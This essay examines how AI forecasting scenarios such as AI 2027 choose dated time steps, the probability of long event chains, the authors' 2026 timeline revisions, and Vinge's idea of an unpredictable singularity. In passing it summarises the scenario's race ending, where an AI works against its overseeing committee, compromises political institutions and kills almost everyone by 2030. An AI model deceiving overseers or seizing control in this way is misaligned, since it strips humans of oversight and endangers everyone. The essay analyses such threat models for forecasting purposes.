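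L doesn't explain the divisions, but an exchange in the comments suggests a possible reason for them. One reader objected that AI progress seems to slow down mysteriously around 2030. L replied that it doesn't slow down. After about 2028, AIs do research at unprecedented speed, but they sometimes need expensive experiments, and so little in the world is limited by a lack of intelligence that "you don't really notice it getting even better". If further AI progress makes little visible difference, there is less reason to shorten the steps. The reader instead expected superintelligence to produce a robot economy that grows as fast as grass within a year or two, which would have been a good reason to use shorter steps.

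L's reply doesn't account for the robots, which multiply faster and faster during the longest part. The scenario measures them by the number of human workers they could replace.

| Year | Human-worker equivalents | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2035 | about 1 billion | |
| 2036 | 3 billion | 3x |
| 2037 | 15 billion | 5x |
| 2038 | 90 billion | 6x |
| 2039 | 600 billion | 6.7x |
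| 2040 | 4.5 trillion | 7.5x |

The robot workforce doubles about twelve times in these five years. If L had given each doubling its own part, the steps would have shortened from between seven and eight months to about four. Instead, L gives the figures for 2037 to 2040 in a single sentence.

Distance from the present is a more likely explanation. The three parts end about two, five and fifteen years after the start of 2025, so each later ending is two and a half to three times as far away as the one before. An author who knows less about the 2030s than about next year might well divide the future this way, even with no view on how fast things will be moving by then.

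Authors have reason to shorten the time steps as progress accelerates, but also to lengthen them for events further in the future, so step length depends partly on when they expect the fastest change. *AI 2027* places it less than three years after publication, close enough that a monthly account still seemed worth attempting. L's story places the fastest growth more than ten years away and covers it in the longest step.

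## What a monthly date claims and how uncertain it is

In *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. A reader could take this as a forecast that such an AI will appear in that month. A reader could also take the date as showing only the order of events, with the coder arriving after China steals the previous model and before AI can do all AI research. Or the reader could focus on the intervals, with the coder arriving one month after the theft and five months before AI can do all AI research.

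One of these readings can be wrong while another is right. If the coder arrives in March 2028 and everything after it is also a year late, every month in the story is wrong, but the order and the intervals are right. If the whole story takes twice as long, the intervals are wrong too, but their proportions are still right.

The order of events could change only if some slip more than others. In the story, an AI that can do all AI research exists in August 2027, and the White House sets up a committee to oversee OpenBrain in October. If research took twice as long from January 2027 while political events stayed on schedule, the committee would come five months before that AI. The committee is a reaction to AI, so it would probably be late as well, but a presidential election would still happen on its fixed date.

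### The probability of a long sequence

If each of a story's twenty steps has a 90% chance of happening, given the earlier ones, the whole story has about a 12% chance of being right (0.9^20). For the whole story to have a 50% chance, each step would need a 96.6% chance.

The chance of each step should be estimated given that the earlier ones happened, because steps in a story like this tend to succeed or fail together. For example, a world where AI can do all AI research is almost certainly one where AI could already write the code. Someone who estimated the chance of each step on its own and then multiplied would usually get too low a figure.

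Dividing a story more finely doesn't by itself make it less likely. Suppose an author writes that X and then Y will happen in 2027, and there is a 20% chance of this. The author then puts X under "March 2027" and Y under "August 2027" and changes nothing else. For simplicity, assume X and Y never fall in the same month and that, if they happen in that order in 2027, all 66 possible pairs of months are equally likely.

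| What a reader takes the headings to claim | Chance of being exactly right | Chance of being right to within a month |
|---|---:|---:|
| X comes before Y in 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| Y also comes five months after X | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| X comes in March and Y in August | 0.3% | 2.7% |

Adding months does no harm if a reader uses them only to keep track of the order of events, but a reader who takes them as dates accepts a claim that is 66 times less likely than the order alone.

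Finer headings encourage an author to add new events, because each heading needs something under it. If twelve monthly sections each add one event with a 90% chance of happening, the story becomes only 28% as likely as it was without them.

### Why detail can make a story seem likelier

People don't always notice that adding detail to a forecast makes it less likely. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, reports an experiment on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland.

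The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the group that saw the more detailed version gave an average estimate more than three times as high.

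The invasion probably made the break in relations seem more likely by supplying a reason for it. A dated scenario does the same for its ending. A reader who finishes *AI 2027* and thinks superintelligence in 2027 more likely than before may be reasonable, having seen a route they hadn't considered. It would be a mistake, though, to think that route more likely than superintelligence in 2027 by any route. *AI 2027* lists the reasonable kind of update as a benefit of writing the scenario, since painting the whole picture can make the writers "realize that a possibility is more or less likely".

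### How wide the authors' own range was

During 2027, the AIs in the story go from mostly doing the job of a research engineer to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The authors call this "roughly our median guess" but say progress could be up to five times faster or slower.

The year's progress would finish in mid-March 2027 at the fast end of that range and at the end of 2031 at the slow end. A month of the story would last six days in the first case and five months in the second. An event dated to the start of August could fall anywhere between the middle of February 2027 and December 2029.

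This range covers only how fast things move once 2027's progress has begun, and the team was also unsure when that would be. While they were writing, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. Scott Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal (single most likely) year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Others on the team had later medians. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is roughly a four-in-five chance that events go more slowly.

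A modal year can come well before the median because an AI milestone can be decades late but only a few years early. An author who writes forwards and always picks the likeliest delay can also end up with a story that is shorter than the likeliest total. Suppose a story has four intervals, and each has a two-thirds chance of taking three months and a one-third chance of taking nine. The author picks three months every time, so the story lasts a year. But the chance that all four intervals are short is only 20%. The likeliest total is 18 months, with a 40% chance.

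The *AI 2027* team also estimated its intervals separately, so it may have avoided most of this error. Still, superintelligence arrives in the story four months before the team's central estimate.

### SE Gyges's objection

In August 2025, the writer SE Gyges gave the length of the chain of events in *AI 2027* as a main objection to the scenario. Gyges argued that many different things each have to happen the way the authors expect, and that if any of them happens differently, more slowly or less impressively, later events become less and less likely. If the timeline turned out to be right anyway, Gyges wrote, it would be "mostly by luck".

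One of the steps Gyges doubted comes at the start of the scenario, where the AIs of 2025 "function more like employees". Gyges thought that real agents needed far more supervision than any employee, and that if the scenario was wrong about autonomy, it was probably wrong about what followed. The scenario had to guess whether AI could become reliable enough to work alone and how much that would speed up research, and nobody could check either guess before doing the work.

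The objection is sound for the story as a whole, but it doesn't distinguish a delayed step from a failed one. If the coder is a year late, the AI researcher may be late too. Later events also don't depend on many of the details. The scenario has a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington in late 2026, and if 2,000 people turned up instead, the next year's events could still happen unchanged. They couldn't happen if AI did little to speed up AI research. So the story depends on far fewer steps than it has claims, though a failure in one of those steps does more damage.

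A reader could also match the story to reality by ability instead of by date, and expect the events of January 2027 whenever real AIs are as good as the story's AIs are in that month. Gyges replied that it is hard to judge how good the AI in the story is at any point, because the authors more or less reduce its ability to a single number. This is a problem because Agent-1 knows more facts than any human but is bad at simple tasks that take a long time, so a real AI could match it in one respect and be a year ahead or behind in the other.

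*AI 2027* doesn't claim that its whole sequence of events is likely. It says that being concrete means depicting "one of many possible futures", and it compares its task to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027. It calls the task impossible but worth attempting, as it is for the US military to game out a war over Taiwan. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that plenty of people say X or Y could happen and some sort of AI takeover might follow, but don't work out what it would look like. Kokotajlo, introducing *AI 2027* in a forum post, hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare.

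This is a good defence of writing a concrete story, but it does little to justify dating events to the month. The authors could have described just as concretely what a government does five months after the coder arrives without saying when the coder arrives. Their better argument for dates is that they let people see years later who was right, though in this case the authors could see sooner.

### The February 2026 grading

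In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with actual events. For each numerical prediction they estimated a pace, where 1 means events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65%. In July they added a note that newer data suggested a pace closer to 75%.

Individual results vary a good deal around the average. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software problems, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, on the other hand, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario has that valuation in June.

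The result also depends on the averaging method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the category averages were the better guide.

They judged most of their own descriptive predictions to be on pace, including the passage about AIs working like employees, which they called "fairly accurate". Six months earlier, Gyges had decided that the same passage had already failed. A dated claim is easy to check only if people agree on what would count as its coming true.

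To turn a pace into new dates, one can count the months from April 2025, when the scenario came out, and divide by the pace. January 2027 is 21 months after April 2025. At a pace of 65%, those 21 months become about 32, which moves the date to December 2027.

| Story date | What happens then | At 65% of the pace | At 75% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Monthly parts begin | December 2027 | August 2027 |
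| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | March 2028 | November 2027 |
| August 2027 | AI that can do all AI research | November 2028 | May 2028 |
| October 2027 | White House committee | February 2029 | August 2028 |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | May 2029 | November 2028 |

The order is the same in every column because the calculation can't change it. The interval from the coder to superintelligence grows from nine months to fourteen months at 65% and to twelve months at 75%.

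All this assumes that reality stays at the same fraction of the story's speed. By the end of 2025, nine months in, reality was moving at 65% of that speed and was only about three months behind. If it kept up with the story from then on, superintelligence would arrive in about March 2028 instead of May 2029. The fourteen-month difference comes from extending the early shortfall over two more years of the story, including the part where AI is supposed to speed up its own development.

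Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't use the simple stretch as their forecast either. They expected computing power for training and companies' research staff to grow more slowly, and with that slowdown their statistical model moved full coding automation to mid-2028 and superintelligence to mid-2030. But Kokotajlo expected full coding automation later, in 2029, with superintelligence about one year after it instead of two. Lifland expected full coding automation in the early 2030s and superintelligence two years after that.

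Moving the dates also changes who would make the decisions. At 75%, the committee's turn comes in August 2028, three months before a presidential election. At 65%, it comes in February 2029, the month after the next president takes office. The stretched story keeps the same AI milestones in the same order, but its politics would need rewriting.

### The forecasts of April and August

The team's forecasts moved closer to the story's timeline during 2026. They predicted the arrival of an Automated Coder, a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. An Automated Coder has arrived when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

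| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives faster progress in coding as the main reason for the April change. METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long they take people. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of this length's doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also cut the task length he required an Automated Coder to handle from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

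By August the team preferred a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The simple version, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), subtracts one from the speedup and assumes the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo thought programmers were working twice as fast with AI, the milestone needed a speedup of 20, and the doubling time was five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

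The month is hard to forecast because a doubling time one week longer would move the date by a month. Kokotajlo's figure of five months was a compromise. Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic implied about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027, but he gave some weight to colleagues who thought the doubling time was longer.

The published ranges are wide. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's range was June 2027 to October 2070. Both forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as the technology allowed.

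Kokotajlo also used the scenario as evidence. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he describes writing a detailed trajectory, waiting, checking whether events are roughly following it or going in an entirely different direction, and then speeding the story up or slowing it down to match. By then the team put reality at 70–90% of the story's pace, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. These dates fit the stretch above if the milestone falls around January 2027 in the story, a little before the superhuman coder. As a result of this comparison, he moved his own forecast one month earlier.

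Some of the improvement since February may come from a change in which predictions the team counted. In August it dropped the older ones, including the mid-2025 test scores, on which the scenario had done badly. That is sensible for measuring the current pace, but the two percentages cover different sets of predictions.

### The November reversal

In November the comparison reversed, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led the team to conclude that AI was speeding up progress more than it does at the same date in *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI. From this they calculate a speedup of 1.7 from AI alone, which puts reality five months ahead of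 the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was under 4% in their most aggressive model.

All six authors now thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Before the report, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The six also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028.

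The "five months ahead" estimate is imprecise, because METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase at the low end too, AI alone would give a speedup of about 1.24, roughly what the story has in early 2026. At the high end, reality would be between the story's March and June 2027. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can do little to narrow the range.

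The team's own methods also give dates more than a year apart. Its full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027 for the AI researcher. A simpler extrapolation gives July or September, and one based on how much faster employees think they are working gives mid-2028.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can dramatically change when things happen. He warned against plans that fail if the crucial events don't come in 2027 and against plans that assume they won't.

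In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's study of the automation of AI research gives no evidence about how long it takes to get from an AI that can do AI research to one that beats experts at everything else. People who expect a long wait often think that companies will need data from other fields, which faster AI research won't necessarily provide. If they are right, the events the story dates to December could happen years late, even if those it dates to August happen on time.

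### What remains of the monthly sequence

The dates have little support as forecasts of particular months. In February, the 65% stretch put the story's AI researcher in November 2028, and nine months later the same team expected it in 2027. It might even arrive in August 2027, as in the story, but progress would have been slower than in the story at first and then faster. One correct month wouldn't show that the team could forecast to the month.

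The AI milestones have stayed in order, which isn't very impressive because their definitions nearly guarantee it. An AI that can do all AI research can do the coding, and one that beats humans at everything can do the research. The order of political events is a better test, and the story has already gone wrong on it. In its mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government brings the country's AI research together and directs most new chips to a single site. In August Lifland and colleagues wrote that this didn't seem to have happened, although they thought the section was roughly right to put China's best models six months behind. If China does this later, it will follow some events that it precedes in the story.

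The intervals are still untested, because the story's nine months to superintelligence start with the superhuman coder, and the forecasts made in 2026 all put even the slightly weaker Automated Coder in the future. In February, one grader expected it to take about one year to get from full coding automation to superintelligence, and the other expected about two. Both estimates are longer than the story's nine months but well within the range in the authors' box.

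## The argument for stopping before the singularity

*What 2026 looks like* gives no date for superintelligence because Kokotajlo ended the story before AI began to improve itself. In 2021 he presented this as a pause. He meant to continue to singularity, extinction or utopia, but first wanted readers' comments on the years up to 2026.

Four years later he gave another account, telling Patel that he had reached 2027, when AI was starting to automate AI research, and found it so confusing and uncertain that he "basically just deleted the last chapter". In his introduction to *AI 2027*, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that he had "chickened out".

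The two accounts are compatible, since he might well have asked for help with a year he found confusing. But pausing for feedback suggests that he could have continued once he had comments, while deleting a chapter suggests that he had tried to continue and didn't trust the result. The later account also relies on memory. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, from the same year, he called his memory of the original workshop "pretty rusty" and at first dated the workshop to 2019.

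### Vinge's unwritten story

The idea that writers get stuck at superhuman intelligence is much older. In 1962 Vernor Vinge, later a mathematician and science fiction writer, was planning a story in his last year of high school about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he explained the plot to his younger sister, who thought it sounded dull except for the part about the chimpanzee that would try the link first. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story, which had an obvious ending, and saved the "important story, the one with a human hero" for later. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, published the chimpanzee story in 1966.

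Vinge never wrote the important story. He explained why in another collection, *True Names and Other Dangers*. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article about predicting agents smarter than oneself, now opens with that passage. Vinge had once tried "something similar", and Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge quotes only that opening, and the explanation that follows is his own. He had extended a technology in the obvious direction and "found myself precipitated over an abyss". He thought writers would have the same trouble whenever they imagined an intelligence greater than theirs.

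Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, describes the same difficulty as one that had spread through the profession, though he doesn't mention Campbell's letter. Writers of technically careful science fiction "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set the unimaginable parts millions of years away, but their extrapolations now put them in the near future. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Of what would happen a month or two after its arrival, he wrote, "I have only analogies to point to", and he compared it to the rise of humankind.

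The last part of his essay does go past the singularity, though, and discusses what greatly superhuman minds might be like. He expected them to communicate far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge pieces of themselves. But he described no events and gave no dates, so he seems to have thought that some general description was possible even though a story wasn't.

In later interviews Vinge made a stronger claim, that people living before the singularity couldn't understand what comes after it, even if someone explained it to them. In Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he says that Mark Twain, brought forward to the 21st century, would understand it in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. If humans are in the goldfish's position, even a correct scenario would be useless, because its readers couldn't follow it.

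Novelists can avoid the singularity by changing the world of the story. Vinge told Blaschke that one way is a disaster big enough to set technology back. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he instead divided the galaxy into zones and made superhuman intelligence impossible in some of them. Forecasters can't invent a law of physics, but *AI 2040* gets some of the same benefit from international politics, which holds superintelligence back for ten years and so also adds ten years that can be described in human terms.

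### The argument in steps

Neither Vinge nor Kokotajlo set the argument out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. After a certain date, what happens depends mostly on agents smarter than the author.
2. The author can't predict in detail what those agents will choose to do.
3. An author shouldn't publish details as a forecast if they can't predict them.
4. So a scenario that is meant as a forecast should stop at that date.

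Kokotajlo's stated reason for deleting his chapter doesn't quite fit the point where he stopped. AI was then starting to automate research, which it can speed up well before it is smarter than the person writing about it. *AI 2027* treats the speedup and the intelligence gap as separate problems. In a box before January 2027, it warns that AI's effects on its own development make the trends harder to predict. In October, it adds that predicting the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most domains is now guesswork, and compares this to predicting the chess moves of a much better player.

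The two warnings are nine months apart, so an author who worried only about smarter agents could have written most of 2027. In 2021 Kokotajlo was writing a year at a time, so he had no obvious place to stop between the two problems. When he dropped the chapter, he cut the more predictable months along with the less predictable ones.

People also keep making important decisions for a while after smarter AI exists. The two endings of *AI 2027* split over a human committee's vote. Kokotajlo gave another example in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. In one of the team's war games, the players had mildly superhuman AIs build a working lie detector. The American and Chinese governments could then test each other's leaders every day for treaty violations, which made a treaty much easier to trust. The president also used the detector to check officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and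 a countercoup. The players could find these outcomes without outthinking a superintelligence, because they only had to guess that the AIs could build the detector and then ask what people would do with it.

How the agents are smarter also matters. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human's that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. An author could in principle keep up with one fast mind by taking longer over each of its decisions. But by September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of its newest AI at about 50 times human speed. Five people working for half a year do two and a half years of work in total, and those copies would do that much thinking in about five seconds. Each copy is also better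 at AI research than any human, even at human speed, so taking more time wouldn't be enough to keep up.

### What the chess comparison supports

Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So a weaker player can't predict them all, but can still predict that Deep Blue will try to win and will probably succeed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. According to the Arbital page *Vinge's Principle*, as a chess program gets stronger, people can be more sure that it will win but less sure of its next move.

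In a thought experiment from Arbital, a chess player writes down how likely each legal move seems before each of Deep Blue's moves. Another opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, weighted by the player's probabilities. The player has the same expectations about either opponent's next move, but should expect a much easier game against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it has probably found something the player missed, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

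This is a problem for an author who writes a scenario forwards, filling in a superintelligence's actions one at a time and picking whatever seems plausible. Those choices come from the same kind of list that RandomBlue uses, so the AI in the story will be about as good a strategist as its author, even if the author correctly expects a real one to be far better. A reader who finds a hole in the AI's plan has found a limit of the author's ability and hasn't shown that a real superintelligence would fail.

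So it may be possible to predict some of what happens after the singularity, but chess is an unusually favourable case. Deep Blue's programmers knew it was trying to win, whereas the *AI 2027* team admits to a lot of uncertainty about what goals early systems of this kind would have. Some predictions don't depend on knowing the goals. Explorers who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that the cables moved electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, an author might expect a superintelligence to want energy and computing power whatever its goals were, though that is much less than knowing how the story ends.

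A forecast that superintelligence would win also depends on what it starts with, since a grandmaster with only a king and a pawn will lose to a decent amateur who has all their pieces. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China also has an advanced AI. If two players are close in strength and both far better than the author, the author can't predict the moves or the winner.

A story with dates has a further problem, because Vingean uncertainty might justify an author in predicting how a contest ends but gives very little help in predicting the month. Someone who is sure of losing to Deep Blue still doesn't know whether it will take 25 moves or 60. They could look up how long such games usually last, but an author writing about superintelligence has no past cases to consult.

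### The case for writing the details anyway

The *AI 2027* team accepted that they couldn't predict a superhuman AI's moves, but they still wrote specific moves into the scenario. They could have stopped at "an abstract claim" that the AI's intelligence would find a way to victory, but they thought this would lose much of the project's value. Having to be concrete had given them a much better sense of the strategic situation.

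That is a good reason to write the later chapters, but it isn't yet a reason to publish them. While he was at OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario that he kept private. Writing it made him realise that once one company starts an intelligence explosion, the companies a few months behind will suddenly have an interest in calling for safety regulation. (The idea later reached readers in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's competitors call for regulation in July 2027.) He may also have learned something from the chapter he deleted.

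The reason to publish a scenario is to let other people find its mistakes. The team invited readers to write their own scenarios, branching off wherever they think *AI 2027* first goes wrong, which they couldn't do from a line like "the AI finds a way to win". Kokotajlo told Collier that writing a possibility out in full can also count against it, because sometimes "you can't fix the plot holes", and an author who skips from superintelligence to victory can miss those holes.

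If a team of humans can find one workable route to an outcome, a smarter agent can probably find it too, or a better one. Details after the singularity can therefore help to show that an outcome is possible. If the team can't supply them, that does little to show that the outcome is impossible, because the agent might find a route that the team missed.

The rule against publishing unpredictable details would also rule out much of what comes before the singularity. In *AI 2027* the sitting vice president wins the 2028 election. Kokotajlo says the team asked people in Washington what to expect, found that nobody knew, and went with their best guess. Nobody proposes that every scenario should stop at the next election. An author can at least list the likely candidates in an election, while a superintelligence might do something that isn't on anyone's list. That is a reason to trust the later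 details less, but an author can publish them and tell readers to do so.

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* runs from about the 2010s to the 2070s. Vinge told Lightspeed that, according to Stross, by the 2070s the book was no longer a serious claim about what a world after the singularity would be like. Stross had in effect stopped forecasting but went on with the story. Even if the steps leading to its conclusion are sound, the argument for stopping before the singularity only requires an author to stop forecasting, not to end the story. *AI 2027* also continues past its October warning, in longer steps from 2028 on.

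### Other reasons for stopping

A stopping point shows where an author thinks prediction breaks down only if the author stopped for that reason. An author may also stop because the story is finished, as with the one about the chimpanzee, or because time runs out. The team that eventually wrote about 2027 spent far more time on the work than Kokotajlo had in 2021.

Authors also risk their reputations. Scott Alexander told Patel that forecasts like *AI 2027* usually end in total humiliation. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo says this is partly why so few people write scenarios, since nobody can criticise an unwritten prediction. He expected 2027 to be "a mess", with many people attacking his team for whatever they had got wrong. His remark that he chickened out in 2021 could refer to this fear as easily as to confusion.

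By the time he went back to 2027, he had a team, war games and a well-regarded earlier forecast, and the year was 21 months away instead of almost five and a half years. The intelligence explosion was still very hard to predict, as the team warned, but this time he published. So the difficulty of forecasting probably wasn't the whole reason he stopped before 2027 in the 2021 forecast. Effort and nerve seem to have mattered too.

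### How the published years turned out

In June 2026, halfway through the last year of the 2021 story, Collier reviewed it with Kokotajlo and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". Astral Codex Ten had been just as enthusiastic a year earlier, but listed exceptions. The table combines the main results.

| In the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training runs cost over $100 million by 2023, and revenue covers them | Both happened |
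| The US and China fight over chip restrictions in 2024 | US controls came in late 2022 |
| New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Most factories were late and the shortage got worse |
| AI matches expert humans at the game Diplomacy in 2025 | An AI did well in late 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI |
| In 2025, developers focus on having models work for longer before they answer | They did |
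| AI propaganda spreads from 2024, and political groups end up with separate internets by 2026 | Largely didn't happen |
| The age of the AI assistant begins in 2026 | It did |

Chip controls came about a year and a half earlier than the story predicted and the factories came later, so stretching all its dates by the same factor would not correct them. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years for the technical advances.

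He also got some results right for the wrong reasons. He expected AI agents to come from combining language models with game-playing AI, and to learn partly by playing games such as Diplomacy. Capable agents did arrive in 2025, but companies had trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. Such errors matter more in a scenario than in a list of predictions, because a scenario is supposed to show how one event leads to another.

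Kokotajlo's biggest miss was on propaganda. He had expected Western liberals and conservatives to be using entirely separate technology by 2026. He recalls that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to be on the left and to be using moderation to influence debate. He assumed that they would keep doing this, with AI, and that their opponents would build their own services in response. Instead the companies mostly stopped, and some changed sides. He is still unsure how wrong he was, since the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

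Counting the story's correct predictions makes it look more accurate than weighting each prediction by its length would. The parts for 2024 and 2026 make up 70% of the text, and much of both is about propaganda and censorship, the subject Kokotajlo wrote most about and predicted least accurately.

### What the record says about the missing year

The 2021 story has a good record partly because Kokotajlo left out the year he trusted least. Suppose an author writes six yearly parts with equal numbers of claims, and 70% of the claims in the first five parts come true but only 20% of those in the sixth. The author's record is 62% if they publish all six parts and 70% if they delete the sixth. It would be 70% however accurate the deleted part was, so readers can't use the published record to judge that part.

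A good record is some evidence of skill, and a skilled forecaster will probably do better than others on a hard year too, but the missing year needed a different kind of skill. Kokotajlo could forecast the years he published by extending existing trends, such as the growth in model size that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had studied, and asking what the obvious next step would be. He thinks dozens of people who followed the field could have done as well, and that he was mostly writing down what the experts already knew. In 2021, no expert had experience of AI that speeds up its own development. His worst mistake was about how companies and political groups would respond to AI, and any account of an intelligence explosion has to cover many such responses.

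The deleted chapter may have been right about when AI would start to automate AI research. He says the chapter put this in 2027, and by November 2026 his team thought that AI able to replace a company's researchers would probably arrive in 2027. But he first described the chapter publicly in 2025, on the day he published another story in which the same thing happens in 2027, so his account is weak evidence that he predicted it in 2021.

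## Why the story moves to yearly steps after superhuman AI

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the time step grows from a month to a year just after superintelligence arrives. This is odd if short steps are meant for times of fast change. In September 2027, OpenBrain's AIs think at about 50 times human speed, so that month's part covers about four years of thinking at human speed. In 2028 they average 200 times human speed, so the year covers 200 years of such thinking. At four years per part, 2028 would have needed about 48 parts, or nearly one a week.

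One section of *AI 2027* opens in the middle of the year with the remark that "a century has passed" among the AIs in six months. A note gives the calculation (200 times half a year) and adds that institutions could rise and fall and many scientific revolutions could occur in that time, but the story doesn't describe any of these events.

The authors don't explain why the story moves to yearly steps. One possible reason is that human choices have stopped mattering by 2028. Another is that factories and robots multiply more slowly than software improves. Or the authors may have felt able to defend a broad outcome but not a monthly account of how it came about.

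### The point of no return

The point of no return is the date after which humans can no longer change the outcome. It may pass unnoticed, before any visible catastrophe. In the race ending, it falls at about the end of 2027. The December section describes that month as "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. The AI kills almost everyone about two and a half years later, in mid-2030. Until then, people enjoy cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income, and most think the danger has passed.

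AI 2027 switches from monthly to yearly parts at the point of no return. The three yearly parts together are only slightly longer than the part for October 2027. This suits the scenario's purpose, which was to start a conversation about where the world is heading and how to steer it. Readers interested in steering have good reason to study October 2027, when a committee votes 6–4 to keep using an AI that may be working against it. A monthly account of 2029 would describe events that nobody could still redirect.

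The race ending also leaves out the November 2028 presidential election. Americans presumably still vote, but the result wouldn't affect anything that follows. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI becomes so important in the scenario that "the history of the world becomes the history of AI".

Governments still act in this part of the story, though they no longer decide much. A large part of the 2029 section is about an agreement between the United States and China to end their arms build-up, but the AIs propose its central term, and by then political institutions are too compromised to resist them.

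Losing control isn't enough to justify long steps, however. Historians write hour-by-hour accounts of volcanic eruptions, which nobody could have stopped. An author who wanted readers to feel what it would be like to live through 2029 would probably use short steps too. Loss of control explains the yearly steps only if the team cared mainly about decisions, which seems to be true.

### How fast a robot economy could grow

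In 2028 the story's main subject shifts from AI research to industry. Both countries set up special economic zones, where the government waives most regulations and AIs direct the building of factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year if they had to supply themselves entirely, and it doubles faster because they can also trade with the human economy. Each yearly part of the story therefore covers at least one doubling.

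Economic growth in the story also speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years, a factor of about 32. The world economy now doubles roughly every twenty years. If it grew 32 times as fast, it would double every seven or eight months and triple in a year.

To estimate what a robot economy could do, they start with a car factory. By their figures, Tesla's factory in Shanghai probably weighs well under a million tons and produces 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so it makes its own weight in cars in less than eight months. They infer that a fully robotic economy might copy itself in less than a year. This may be too optimistic, since a car factory doesn't make its own steel or electricity, and an economy that copies itself also has to copy the mines and power stations.

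The authors think their estimate could instead be far too cautious. Some plant and insect populations double in weeks, and bacteria reproduce in hours. Their most extreme example is a robot economy resembling a new kind of algae that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months.

| Case | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---:|---:|
| World economy today | about 20 years | 3.5% |
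| Fastest-developing countries | under 10 years | over 7% |
| Robot economy that supplies itself | about 1 year | 2x |
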